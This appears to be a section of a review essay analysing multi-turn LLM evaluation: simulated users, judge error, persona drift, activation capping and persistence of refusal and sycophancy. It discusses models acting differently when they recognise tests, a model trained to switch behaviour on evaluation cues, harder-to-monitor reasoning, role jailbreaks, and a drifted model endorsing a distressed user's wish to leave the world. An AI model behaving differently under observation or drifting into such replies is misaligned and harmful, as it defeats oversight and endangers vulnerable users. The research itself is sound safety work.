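Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to models answering too early, guessing the missing details and then relying on their own wrong answers. Comparing tasks given in one message with tasks spread over several can't confirm this explanation, because the two conditions differ in many ways. Li and colleagues tested it on finished conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

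Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the edit also shortened the context, a second test on 264 conversations used filler as long as the original replies. The score rose by 0.068 with the long filler and 0.069 with the short filler, so the shorter context doesn't explain the gain.

The average effect is small, but there were large effects in both directions. Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 0.223 on calls to software tools but lowered them by 0.133 on Python functions, where earlier drafts are presumably useful. The overall effect was negative for DeepSeek V3.2. A model's earlier replies can therefore lead it into errors, but they also contain work that it needs.

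Li and colleagues looked for the replies responsible by replacing one assistant reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations. Of the 157 conversations with a right-or-wrong answer, 48.4% could be turned from failure to success. Most individual replacements changed nothing, and about 11% made the result worse.

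These percentages may be too high as estimates of the edits' effect. The researchers selected conversations that had failed, and some failures would succeed on a second attempt without any edit. Each conversation also had about six chances to recover, one for each reply they replaced. When they reran 60 of the strongest effects twice more, only 43 fell into the same class (better, unchanged or worse) all three times, even at temperature zero. A fair baseline would replay each unedited conversation equally often and count how many recover. The average over all 2,973 conversations doesn't depend on selecting failures, so it is sounder evidence that earlier replies matter, although the effect is much smaller.

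Li and colleagues also searched the internals of one of the models, Qwen3-14B, for a measure that would identify the influential replies. Replacements that helped tended to change later activations more than replacements that made no difference, but the amount of attention a reply received did not distinguish the two. No internal measure worked on all three tasks they examined. In this case, editing the transcript identified the influential replies more directly than measuring activations.

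### Simulated users and automated judges

Running hundreds of thousands of conversations is practical only if a model plays the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much this substitution matters, using τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people take the place of the simulated customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators.

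The transcripts suggest why. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% of the people's messages. Simulators also tended to give the details at the start and complained less when something went wrong. Telling a simulator to behave more like the people in the study brought some habits closer to theirs but made the overall match worse in a small trial. The people were also playing a role, so they may have been more patient than customers whose flights had really been cancelled.

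Checking simulated conversations one at a time may miss such differences, because any single polite message looks plausible and the problem shows only when nearly all of them are polite. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares distributions over about 1,000 real dialogues and their simulated counterparts.

Laban and colleagues expect that their simulated user makes the task easier than real users would, and that the true loss is therefore larger than the one they measured. The τ-bench result also suggests this, but it comes from customer service, so it can't be used to calculate a correction for mathematics or code. The problem is more worrying in studies of pressure, because a simulated user that rarely acts annoyed may never push hard enough to change the model's answer.

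Scoring also introduces errors. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same questionnaire as the people. It rated the agent as more human-like than they did, by 55% of the scale's range, but slightly underrated how well the agent completed the tasks. The benchmark's automatic score, which checks the final state of a database, also disagreed with the people. They judged 70.6% of the tasks it marked as failed to be successes, and 33% of the tasks it marked as successful to be failures or only partly successful. The people aren't always right, since a customer may leave satisfied without knowing that the agent booked the wrong fare. But the disagreement is large enough that a success rate is hard to interpret unless the researcher says who or what judged success.

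Judge errors matter most for rare behaviour. If a model insults the user in 100 of 10,000 sessions, a judge that catches 90% of those sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 90 sessions correctly and 198 wrongly. The apparent rate is then 2.9% rather than 1%, and more than two thirds of the flags are wrong. Missed cases also raise the upper bound on the rate when the judge flags nothing. With this judge, no flags in $n$ sessions puts the rate below about 3.3/$n$, rather than the 3/$n$ for a judge that misses nothing. A researcher can estimate both error rates by having people read a random sample of flagged and unflagged sessions.

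### Tests that a model may recognise

All these estimates depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, but it may behave differently if the context contains signs of a test. In the blackmail scenario described earlier, a Claude model often wrote that the situation was a test. Transcripts that include a model's written reasoning may also reveal such suspicions. However, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

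Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, since retitled *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, turns this worry into a formal argument. *Alignment* here means that a model follows the intended standards in every situation, whether or not anyone tests it. The argument has three premises:

1. The evaluator observes the model's behaviour in only a finite set of conversations.
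2. The model's behaviour can depend on a clue $z$ that is correlated with being tested, such as the wording of a system prompt.
3. Two possible models behave identically in all the tested conversations, given any clue that occurs there, but differently in some others.

For a test conversation with user messages $u_t$ and replies $r_t$, write $h_t$ for everything up to and including $u_t$. The probability that model $\theta$ produces the transcript is

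$$P_\theta(\text{transcript} \mid z) = \prod_t P(u_t \mid h_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\; \pi_\theta(r_t \mid h_t, z)$$

The first factor describes the evaluator and is the same for both models. The second is the probability of the model's reply, which is also the same by the third premise. Each possible transcript therefore has the same probability under both models, so no method of scoring transcripts can tell the models apart, however many times the tests are run.

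The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from the third premise. Two systems that differ only in untested cases will pass the same tests, even if neither can recognise a test. The second premise explains why the untested cases might be the ones that matter, and why more tests of the same recognisable kind may not reveal them.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. One is careful, and the other takes shortcuts when guardrails are sparse. In the tests, guardrails always mark the danger. Across 100,000 test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the shortcut-taking agent 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%. An evaluator who had included layouts without guardrails would have noticed the difference at once. Any particular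 difference between two models would show up in some test, but no finite set of tests can rule out every difference.

The proof doesn't address whether ordinary training produces models of the second kind. Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to output one label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. About 1,500 examples were enough for the model to choose the correct label every time on new user prompts. This shows that a small model can learn such a switch when the training data explicitly contain it, but it is weak evidence that a switch would arise without anyone teaching it.

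The switch was also sensitive to wording. With reworded system prompts, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and only one of those 459 was the deployment label.

The paper also shows that the probability of any given behaviour can differ between tests and real use by at most $\sqrt{2I}$. Here $I$ is the information that the model's input carries about which situation it is in, measured in natural-logarithm units, with both situations equally likely. If $I$ is 0.02, the limit is 20 percentage points, and if $I$ is 0.0002, it is 2 points. Evaluators can reduce $I$ by making tests resemble real use, for example by forking real conversations where users have agreed to it. If the test sessions are a random sample of real ones, the 3/$n$ bound applies to real use as well. The sessions still wouldn't identify which of the two models the evaluator has, but for many decisions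 only the rate of bad behaviour matters.

Santos-Grueiro suggests adding activations to the evidence, because two models may give the same replies through different computations. He does not claim this solves the problem in general, and he notes that nobody has established which internal features would indicate alignment in all contexts.

Recording activations during the tests can fail for the same reason that recording replies does. If two copies of a model differ only in the starting vector for one rare token, their activations and replies will be identical in every test conversation without that token. Comparing the weights would reveal the difference, but the evaluator would still have to work out what effect it has.

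## Drift: when the model's character changes over a conversation

*Drift* is a gradual shift away from the model's starting behaviour or character during a session. For example, a model has drifted if it begins as a cautious assistant and gradually comes to write as the user's only true friend by turn 15. If the model changes in one step because the user told it to play a best friend, the change is abrupt, and a researcher would look for the cause in that message.

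Averaging over sessions can make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose the same sudden change occurs once in each of 100 sessions, spread evenly over turns 1 to 10. The average then moves by the same small amount at every turn, although no session changed gradually. To show drift, a researcher therefore needs the *trajectory* of individual sessions, the sequence of values that the measured quantity takes from turn to turn.

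A change of topic can also look like drift. A model that debugs code at turn 3 and helps with a condolence letter at turn 12 should sound different at each. Researchers can control for this by asking the same question at several points in the conversation and comparing the answers.

Researchers also have to decide what the model drifts from, which may be an instruction in the system prompt, the behaviour of another model, or the character the developer gave it in training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses "persona drift" for a gradual departure from the personality the provider specified. It relates this drift to the patterns that emerge when models talk to each other, which a later section covers.

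### Instructions that fade

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an influential early measurement of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of a chatbot their own system prompts, such as an instruction always to reply in French, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. Afterwards they returned to each round, replaced the other chatbot's message with a fixed question and let the model answer again. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. This method uses forking to measure drift, since the question stays the same and only the conversation before it grows.

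Across 200 conversations between two chatbots, with instructions drawn from a set of 100, Llama 2 70B followed its own instruction less and less as the conversations went on. It also gradually began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that chatbot's messages.

Li and colleagues looked for a cause of the drift by measuring attention in a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. In the attention head they plotted, the share of attention that went to the system prompt stayed nearly constant within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They offer this *attention decay* as a hypothesis, because two things can decline together without one causing the other. A method that raises attention to the system prompt reduced the drift and lowered performance less than two alternatives did. This fits the hypothesis, but more attention to an instruction might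 reduce drift even if attention decay didn't cause it.

Some behaviours are harder to score than speaking French. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift with an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The drift at turn $t$ is the distance between the vectors for two of the model's answers to the same question, one given at that turn and the other before the conversation began. This works for any question, but the distance doesn't show in what way the answer changed.

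### Does drift level off?

It would be natural to expect drift to keep growing as a conversation gets longer. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a level instead. At each turn they compared the test model's probabilities for the next tokens, $q_t$, with those of a reference model, $p_t$, that had the same conversation as input:

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\ln\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

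This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows when the test model gives high probability to words that the reference gives low probability. If there are only two possible words, and the test model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the reference gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. The reference was GPT-4.1, which also received the user's original goal.

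In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational tone and then for a personal anecdote. In another, models played the customer in τ-bench, so the drift measured was the simulated user's. The models tested were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B. In both experiments, the divergence fluctuated without growing steadily. When the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, the average divergence fell by 6–12%, and a judge model's rating of how well the customer kept to the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

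To support the claim of a stable level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t, \qquad \hat D^{*} = -\frac{a}{b}$$

They interpret a negative $b$ as a restoring force that pulls the model back towards the level $\hat D^{*}$. But the slope would also be about −1 without any such force if the divergence at each turn were a fresh random draw around a fixed average, because a high value would usually be followed by a lower one. The fitted slopes for Llama-3.1-70B were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. These results still count against steady growth in divergence over eight turns, but they don't show that anything pulls the model back.

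Some other fitted values are odd. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44. In this equation, that means every deviation changes sign and grows by 44% at the next turn instead of shrinking. Eight turns give only seven changes to fit, so this may be noise. The estimated level for the 70B model also rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift.

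A more basic limitation is that GPT-4.1's input included everything the test model had written. If both models became more casual by the same amount, the divergence between them would stay flat. The measure captures disagreement with GPT-4.1 rather than distance from turn 1, so the test model could drift a good deal, in the sense defined above, without the divergence changing.

A newer study also found that reminders reduce drift, but it measured drift differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 14 exchanges each. After every two exchanges, four judge models rated the latest messages on an 18-item clinical scale. Repeating the full description of the student slowed the drift in these ratings by 35–38%,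 and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. An instruction that named the particular behaviours to correct slowed it by 87%, but no method eliminated it.

The 87% figure probably overstates how well that method works. The monitoring model that wrote the instructions could see the judges' ratings on each item, and the same judges measured the outcome on the same scale. A different scale, or human raters, would show whether the student had become more consistent overall or only on those 18 items.

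How soon drift begins also depends on the model. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others only after tens of steps, and one barely drifted. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the usual assistant manner. Compacting the context (replacing earlier text with a shorter version) did not reliably do so.

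### A direction for the usual assistant

Even without a system prompt, a model has a default character, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this character in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They began with a list of 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. For each role they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. A judge model rated how fully each reply was in role, and the researchers discarded those that were not. They then averaged the residual stream at the middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining replies, which gave one vector $r_i$ per role. (Replies that were only partly in role went into separate vectors.) They did the same for replies in which the model simply acted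 as itself, to get a vector $m$. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the model as itself and the average of the $n$ roles it fully played:

$$v = m - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

The position of any later reply is the projection of its average activation onto this direction. A high value means the activations resemble those of the usual assistant, and a low value means they resemble those of the model playing someone else.

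Subtracting any two averages gives a direction, so Lu and colleagues also checked whether this one is important. They calculated the direction along which the role vectors vary most, without using any information about which vector was the assistant. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as analyst and evaluator, and the default assistant lay close to the analyst end. The cosine similarity between this direction and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer (a value of 1 would mean they were the same direction).

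The researchers confirmed by steering that the axis affects behaviour. In one example, they told Qwen to play an economist and asked where it came from. It normally replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it, but after they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing further tended to produce mystical or theatrical prose.

Next they measured positions over whole conversations. They wrote five user characters for each of four domains and generated 20 topics for each character, which gave 100 simulated conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The tested model had no system prompt. They used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 in turn as the simulated user, in case one of them behaved unusually.

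In coding conversations, all three models stayed in the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, all three moved away from it, whichever model played the user. Writing conversations fell in between. Llama was most stable in writing and moved furthest in the philosophical discussions. Gemma drifted somewhat in writing, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice.

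The published curves for these domains are averages, so they can't distinguish gradual movement from sudden changes at different turns, but some of the individual conversations in the paper do show a slow decline. The simulated users may have contributed to this decline, since their instructions gave their purpose as "evoking interesting persona behavior". Real people who discuss their problems with a chatbot may steer it less.

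### Position on the axis and harmful replies

Moving away from the usual assistant isn't harmful in itself, since the model may be playing a kindly ghost. To test whether it is connected to harmful behaviour, Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations. They first gave the model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They combined 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions.

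The farther the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harm. These correlations mean that position accounts for about 15–27% of the variation between openings. Much of the rest presumably depends on the role. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon produced more harmful replies.

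These openings moved the model in one step, so the experiment doesn't show that gradual drift has the same effect. The role instruction was still in the context at the second turn, so it could also have caused the harmful reply directly. A stronger test would put the same harmful question at the end of long conversations that had drifted to different positions without any role instruction.

### Activation capping

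If low positions on the axis cause harmful replies, keeping the model from reaching them should reduce harm. *Activation capping* does this by setting a floor $\tau$ for the projection. With $v$ scaled to length 1, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

where $h$ is the activation at one layer and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is its projection onto the axis. If the projection is 2 and the floor is 5, the minimum is −3. The rule then adds 3 units of $v$ to the activation, and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is already 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering would push the activation in both cases.

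Lu and colleagues applied the rule to Qwen and Llama. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role data, close to the average for the ordinary assistant. Changing one layer was not enough, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

The rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that used a role to extract harmful answers. The researchers checked for side effects on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Performance held up overall, and some settings raised a few scores slightly. But the researchers chose the best setting using these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

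The figure of 60% also comes from abrupt changes of role. The evidence on gradual drift is a handful of conversations that the researchers reran with the same user messages and capping switched on. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama, which ended up endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it described the user's messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but the capped version responded more cautiously. These cases are a good reason to try capping on many drifting conversations, but they are too few to estimate how often it helps.

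### Does the model drift, or does the user?

Lu and colleagues also examined what moves a model along the axis. They concluded that its position depends mostly on the latest user message rather than on where the model was before, which complicates the idea of gradual drift. They embedded about 15,000 user messages per model and used regression to predict the position of the model's next reply from the user's message alone. The message explained 53–77% of the variation in position ($R^2$ = 0.53–0.77), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

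If that is right, what looks like drift in the model may mostly be its response to changes in the user's messages. As a conversation about a thesis gradually becomes one about loneliness, for example, the model answers each message in the manner that such a message tends to evoke.

Some simple algebra shows that the two results are compatible with a model that carries nothing over between turns. Suppose its position depends only on the latest message $u_t$, apart from random noise $e_t$:

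$$p_t = f(u_t) + e_t$$

Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in position that the message explains, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between $f(u_t)$ and $f(u_{t-1})$. If these two are linearly related, the latest message explains the following share of the variation in the change from $p_{t-1}$ to $p_t$:

$$R^2_{\text{change}} = \frac{(1-\rho)^2 R^2}{2(1-\rho R^2)}$$

With $R^2$ at 0.65 and unrelated messages, the latest message would explain about 33% of the variance in the change. But consecutive messages in a conversation are usually similar, and a correlation of 0.55 between them lowers this to 10%. If each message instead pushed the model a certain distance from its current position, the message should predict the change well, and it does not.

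The regression still can't rule out an influence from earlier turns, because the latest message contains traces of them. For example, a user who complains that the model is "still hedging" is reacting to its previous replies. The message also reveals the domain, and a regression that only distinguished therapy from coding would predict the position fairly well, even if the movement within each therapy conversation depended on all the earlier turns.

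One of the case studies suggests that a model's behaviour can remain altered after its position has returned to normal. The first message told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, and its position was low from the start. After the user had asked for several ordinary explanations, the position returned to the assistant's normal range. But when the user asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in only half of the samples. The earlier conversation was apparently still affecting its behaviour, a carryover that the next section examines.

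A model's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens in its context, so the disagreement is about which tokens matter. These could be the tokens in the latest user message, the earlier user messages or the model's own replies. A replay experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. A researcher would take 50 therapy-like conversations in which the model's position has fallen by turn 12 and the last user message makes sense on its own. She would then give the model three versions of the context, sample its next reply 20 times for each version, and measure the position of each reply. The table shows the expected results under each explanation.

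| Context before the reply | Only the latest message matters | Earlier user messages matter | The model's own replies matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original conversation | Low | Low | Low |
| The same user messages, with steady assistant replies | Low | Low | High |
| The last user message alone | Low | High | High |

To get steady replies, she could have the same model answer the user's messages with capping on, then turn capping off for the final reply. Using a different model's replies would be riskier, because text unlike the model's own might itself change the activations. Intermediate results would mean that more than one part of the context contributes. She should also have judges rate the replies, because the fake passport example shows that a normal position doesn't guarantee normal behaviour.

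Even if only the latest message affected the model's character, conversations could still get worse over time, because users respond to the model. A warm reply may invite a more personal message, which draws a warmer reply. Tests that use isolated messages or a fixed script of user messages would miss drift that arises from this exchange. Reminding the model of its instructions would help only if its replies then stopped encouraging the user to go further.

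### Showing people the activations

If activations reveal changes that are hard to notice in the replies, it might help users to see them. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built a chat window that displays six traits of Llama-3.1-8B, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each trait they computed a direction $v$, the difference between the average activations of replies that express the trait and replies that express its opposite. The raw score is

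$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

where $a$ is the activation at the last token of the user's message, before the model begins its reply. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits.

In the study, 246 participants each chatted with the model twice for ten minutes. Nobody saw scores in the first chat. In the second, 81 people again saw none, 85 saw a chart based only on the system prompt, and 80 saw a chart that changed after every message, along with the history of each trait. Participants rated the model on all six traits before and after chatting. The main measure was the typical gap between their final ratings and the average scores over the conversation.

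People who saw either chart predicted the scores more accurately than people who saw none, by 0.36 standard deviations. Those who saw the changing chart were more accurate than those who saw the fixed one, by 0.32 standard deviations. Confidence rose only among people without a chart, who rated their ability to predict the model 0.41 points higher at the end, on a seven-point scale, although their accuracy had not improved.

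People's judgements improved, and not just their confidence, but only when their ratings were compared with the same kind of activation scores that the chart had shown, which favours the display. Karny and colleagues argue that participants couldn't simply copy the answer, because they had to form an overall judgement from many turns. That is a fair reply for the changing chart, but it doesn't establish that the scores describe the model's behaviour correctly.

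For example, one participant found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy. The chatbot's average empathy score was −0.38, so the study counts the rating as a large error, even though the researchers describe the replies as supportive on the surface. Perhaps the activations reflected a coldness that didn't show in the text, but the score could equally be wrong about these replies. The researchers had checked that the scores closely track the level of a trait requested in a system prompt ($R^2$ of at least 0.90), but that doesn't establish whether the score or the participant's rating is correct when the participant experiences a reply as kind.

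The scores may also reflect the topic rather than the model's character. In another participant's chart, the empathy score started at +0.08, fell to −0.65 after a question about retirement savings, and stayed low for the next nine turns. This participant did find the model uncaring, but a model can answer a financial question drily without changing character. A later section covers whether a direction measures the same thing throughout a conversation.

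In a more direct test, participants would predict how the model will respond to a new message, such as a request for praise of a bad business plan. Other people, who had not seen the scores, could then judge whether the reply matched the prediction.

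## Persistence: when earlier behaviour predicts later behaviour

*Persistence* is the tendency of a behaviour to recur in later turns without the user pressing for it. The fake passport conversation may be an example, since Qwen's earlier role apparently still affected its answers.

Drift is a change in some direction over a session, whereas persistence is how well one turn predicts the next. A model that refuses as often at turn 20 as at turn 2 hasn't drifted, but its refusals may still come in runs. Resistance is how hard a user has to push to change the model's behaviour. A wrong answer can be persistent but not resistant. For example, a model might repeat for ten turns that 91 is prime because nobody objects, then drop the claim as soon as someone mentions 7 × 13.

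A frequent behaviour isn't necessarily persistent. If a model refuses 90% of requests whatever came before, its transcripts will contain long runs of refusals, but knowing the last reply doesn't help predict the next one. To measure persistence, a researcher has to compare how often the behaviour occurs after a reply that shows it with how often it occurs after a reply that doesn't.

### A chain with two states

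*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison and also examined activations from the same conversations. It studied refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, which here means a wrong answer to a factual question, with two datasets for each. Three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) each had 100 conversations of 20 turns per dataset, at temperature zero. The user asked one question from the dataset after another. A program labelled each reply by matching text, for example taking "I can't" as a sign of refusal.

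The researchers describe each conversation as a *Markov chain*, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. There are two states, behaviour present (+) and behaviour absent (−). Counting how often each state follows each gives the transition matrix

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} P(+\mid +) & P(-\mid +) \\ P(+\mid -) & P(-\mid -) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Tr}(T) = P(+\mid +) + P(-\mid -)$$

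The trace, $\text{Tr}(T)$, is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state. If the previous turn makes no difference, the behaviour has the same probability $p$ after either state, so the trace is $p + (1-p) = 1$, however common the behaviour is. A trace above 1 means that the states tend to repeat.

On SORRY-Bench, a set of mostly harmful requests, the three models on average followed a refusal with another refusal with probability 0.90, and a non-refusal with another non-refusal with probability 0.67. The trace is therefore 1.57, and subtracting 1 gives the matrix's second eigenvalue, 0.57. This is also the difference between the refusal rate after a refusal (90%) and after a non-refusal (33%).

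In a two-state chain, this difference shrinks by the same factor at every turn. After $n$ turns it is $0.57^n$:

| Turns later | Refusal rate if the model refused at the start | Refusal rate if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% |
| 2 | 84% | 52% |
| 3 | 81% | 63% |

The gap falls from 57 points to 32.5 and then 18.5, so about two thirds of it is gone after three turns. Both columns approach 77%, the long-run rate these probabilities imply, and the models actually refused 73% of the time.

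The calculation assumes that only the latest turn matters, so the real influence may fade more slowly than calculated. Simhi and colleagues found that behaviour two and three turns back still improved the prediction a little.

### The angle between two averages

For the view from inside, Simhi and colleagues saved the residual stream at the first token of each answer, 85% of the way through the layers. Using half of the saved activations, they computed the average vector for replies with the behaviour, $h_+$, and for replies without it, $h_-$. The angle between the averages follows from

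$$\cos\theta = \frac{h_+ \cdot h_-}{\lVert h_+\rVert\,\lVert h_-\rVert}$$

A small angle means that the two averages point in nearly the same direction. These are the results averaged over the three models, with the angles from the summary that Simhi and colleagues published on their project page:

| Dataset | Rate after the behaviour | Rate after its absence | Trace | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
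| Refusal: SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 1.57 | 51.9° |
| Refusal: Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 1.59 | 42.3° |
| Sycophancy: user is right but unsure | 55% | 23% | 1.33 | 21.6° |
| Sycophancy: user is wrong but claims expertise | 25% | 11% | 1.14 | 24.8° |
| Hallucination: Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 1.13 | 10.9° |
| Hallucination: TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 1.12 | 11.1° |

Refusal has the largest traces and the largest angles, and hallucination has the smallest of both. The table also shows why a single probability can mislead. On Natural Questions, models hallucinated 74% of the time after an earlier hallucination, which Simhi and colleagues cite as evidence that hallucinations reinforce later ones. But the models were also wrong 62% of the time after a correct answer, so most of the 74% reflects how hard the questions are.

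They used the other half of the activations to study transitions. They calculated the rotation, within the plane that contains both averages, that best maps the activations before a transition onto those after it. If a model moved all the way from its typical non-refusal state to its typical refusal state, the rotation would equal the angle $\theta$. On average, transitions between states covered 77% of that angle, and turns that stayed in the same state covered about 3%. They interpret the remaining 23% as a trace of the state the model came from.

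But an incomplete rotation doesn't require memory. The question at which a model switches from answering to refusing is often borderline, and borderline questions might well produce activations between the two averages even in a new conversation. The pattern across datasets also fits poorly with the researchers' interpretation. Transitions were least complete on TriviaQA, where persistence was weakest, covering about half the angle. They covered 94% of it on SORRY-Bench, where persistence was among the strongest. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that the results on transitions are mixed.

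### What the correlation of 0.78 compares

The central result is a Spearman correlation of 0.78 between trace and angle across 18 combinations of model and dataset. A Spearman correlation compares rankings and equals 1 when both measures put the cases in the same order. Combinations with more persistence therefore tend to have larger angles, but this doesn't show that the model gets stuck in the individual conversations where the activations are further apart.

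Even the 18 cases contain less information than their number suggests, because they cluster by behaviour. Within each of the three behaviours, the dataset with the higher average trace has the *smaller* average angle, though two of these differences in trace are tiny, so the reversal may mean little. The rank correlation across the table's six rows is still 0.83, but only because both measures put the three behaviours in the same order. Two unrelated measures would do that one time in six.

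The behaviours differ in other ways that could affect the angle. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry", while wrong answers to trivia questions don't start differently from right ones. Activations at the first token of the answer would then separate refusals from other replies much better than they separate wrong answers from right ones, whether or not the model's earlier replies influenced it.

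The researchers also applied the outside measure to two closed models, whose activations they could not examine. They left out the refusal datasets because the services filter some requests before the model can respond.

| Dataset | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| TriviaQA | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Sycophancy: user is right but unsure | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Sycophancy: user is wrong but claims expertise | 1.05 | 0.99 |

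These traces are broadly similar to those of the open models. Simhi and colleagues take this as an initial indication that closed models may have the same internal structure. I think that goes too far, because the relation between trace and angle comes mainly from differences between behaviours, and the behaviour with the largest values is missing here.

### Similar questions next to each other

A more serious problem with the traces is that the researchers, to make the conversations coherent, followed each question with one similar in meaning. Similar questions often produce similar behaviour, even in a model unaffected by earlier turns.

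Suppose a model always refuses half the questions in a dataset and always answers the other half, so earlier turns have no influence on its behaviour. If the questions are ordered so that each kind is followed by another of the same kind 80% of the time, both probabilities of staying in the same state are 0.8 and the trace is 1.6, which is about as high as the trace for refusal.

When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the traces rose only slightly with the angle. They conclude that a change of topic removes the carryover. But shuffling both makes the history less relevant to the next question and stops neighbouring questions from being alike. In the invented example, shuffling would lower the trace from 1.6 to 1 without changing how the model uses its history.

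Simhi and colleagues call the combination of high persistence and wide separation between two states a "geometric trap". The angles stayed about the same after shuffling, which counts against the idea that separation alone keeps a model in one state. If it did, the model should have stayed in that state in the shuffled conversations too. The trap might operate only when the history is relevant, but then something other than the angle has to explain the difference.

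The paper includes a partial control. The researchers reduced the pool to 200 questions so that questions repeated, and compared Llama's answers to the same question after a turn with the behaviour and after a turn without it. The table gives the difference between the two rates of the behaviour, which is the trace minus 1, next to the difference from the main experiment.

| Dataset | Main experiment, three models | Same question, Llama only |
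|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 57 points | 17 points |
| Do-Not-Answer | 59 points | 5 points |
| Sycophancy: user is right but unsure | 33 points | 20 points |
| Sycophancy: user is wrong but claims expertise | 14 points | 13 points |
| Natural Questions | 13 points | 3 points |
| TriviaQA | 12 points | 3 points |

(The two probabilities behind the right-hand column seem to have the wrong labels in the paper, but their sum is the same either way.)

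The columns aren't strictly comparable because the models and question pools differ. Still, most of the apparent persistence of refusal disappears when the question stays the same, and hardly any remains on Do-Not-Answer. More of the persistence of sycophancy remains. Refusal may have originally ranked well ahead of everything else largely because harmful requests cluster by topic.

The context still has some influence. Between 9% and 33% of the repeated questions in ordered conversations, depending on the dataset, produced both behaviours at different times. Random sampling can't explain this, because Llama ran at temperature zero.

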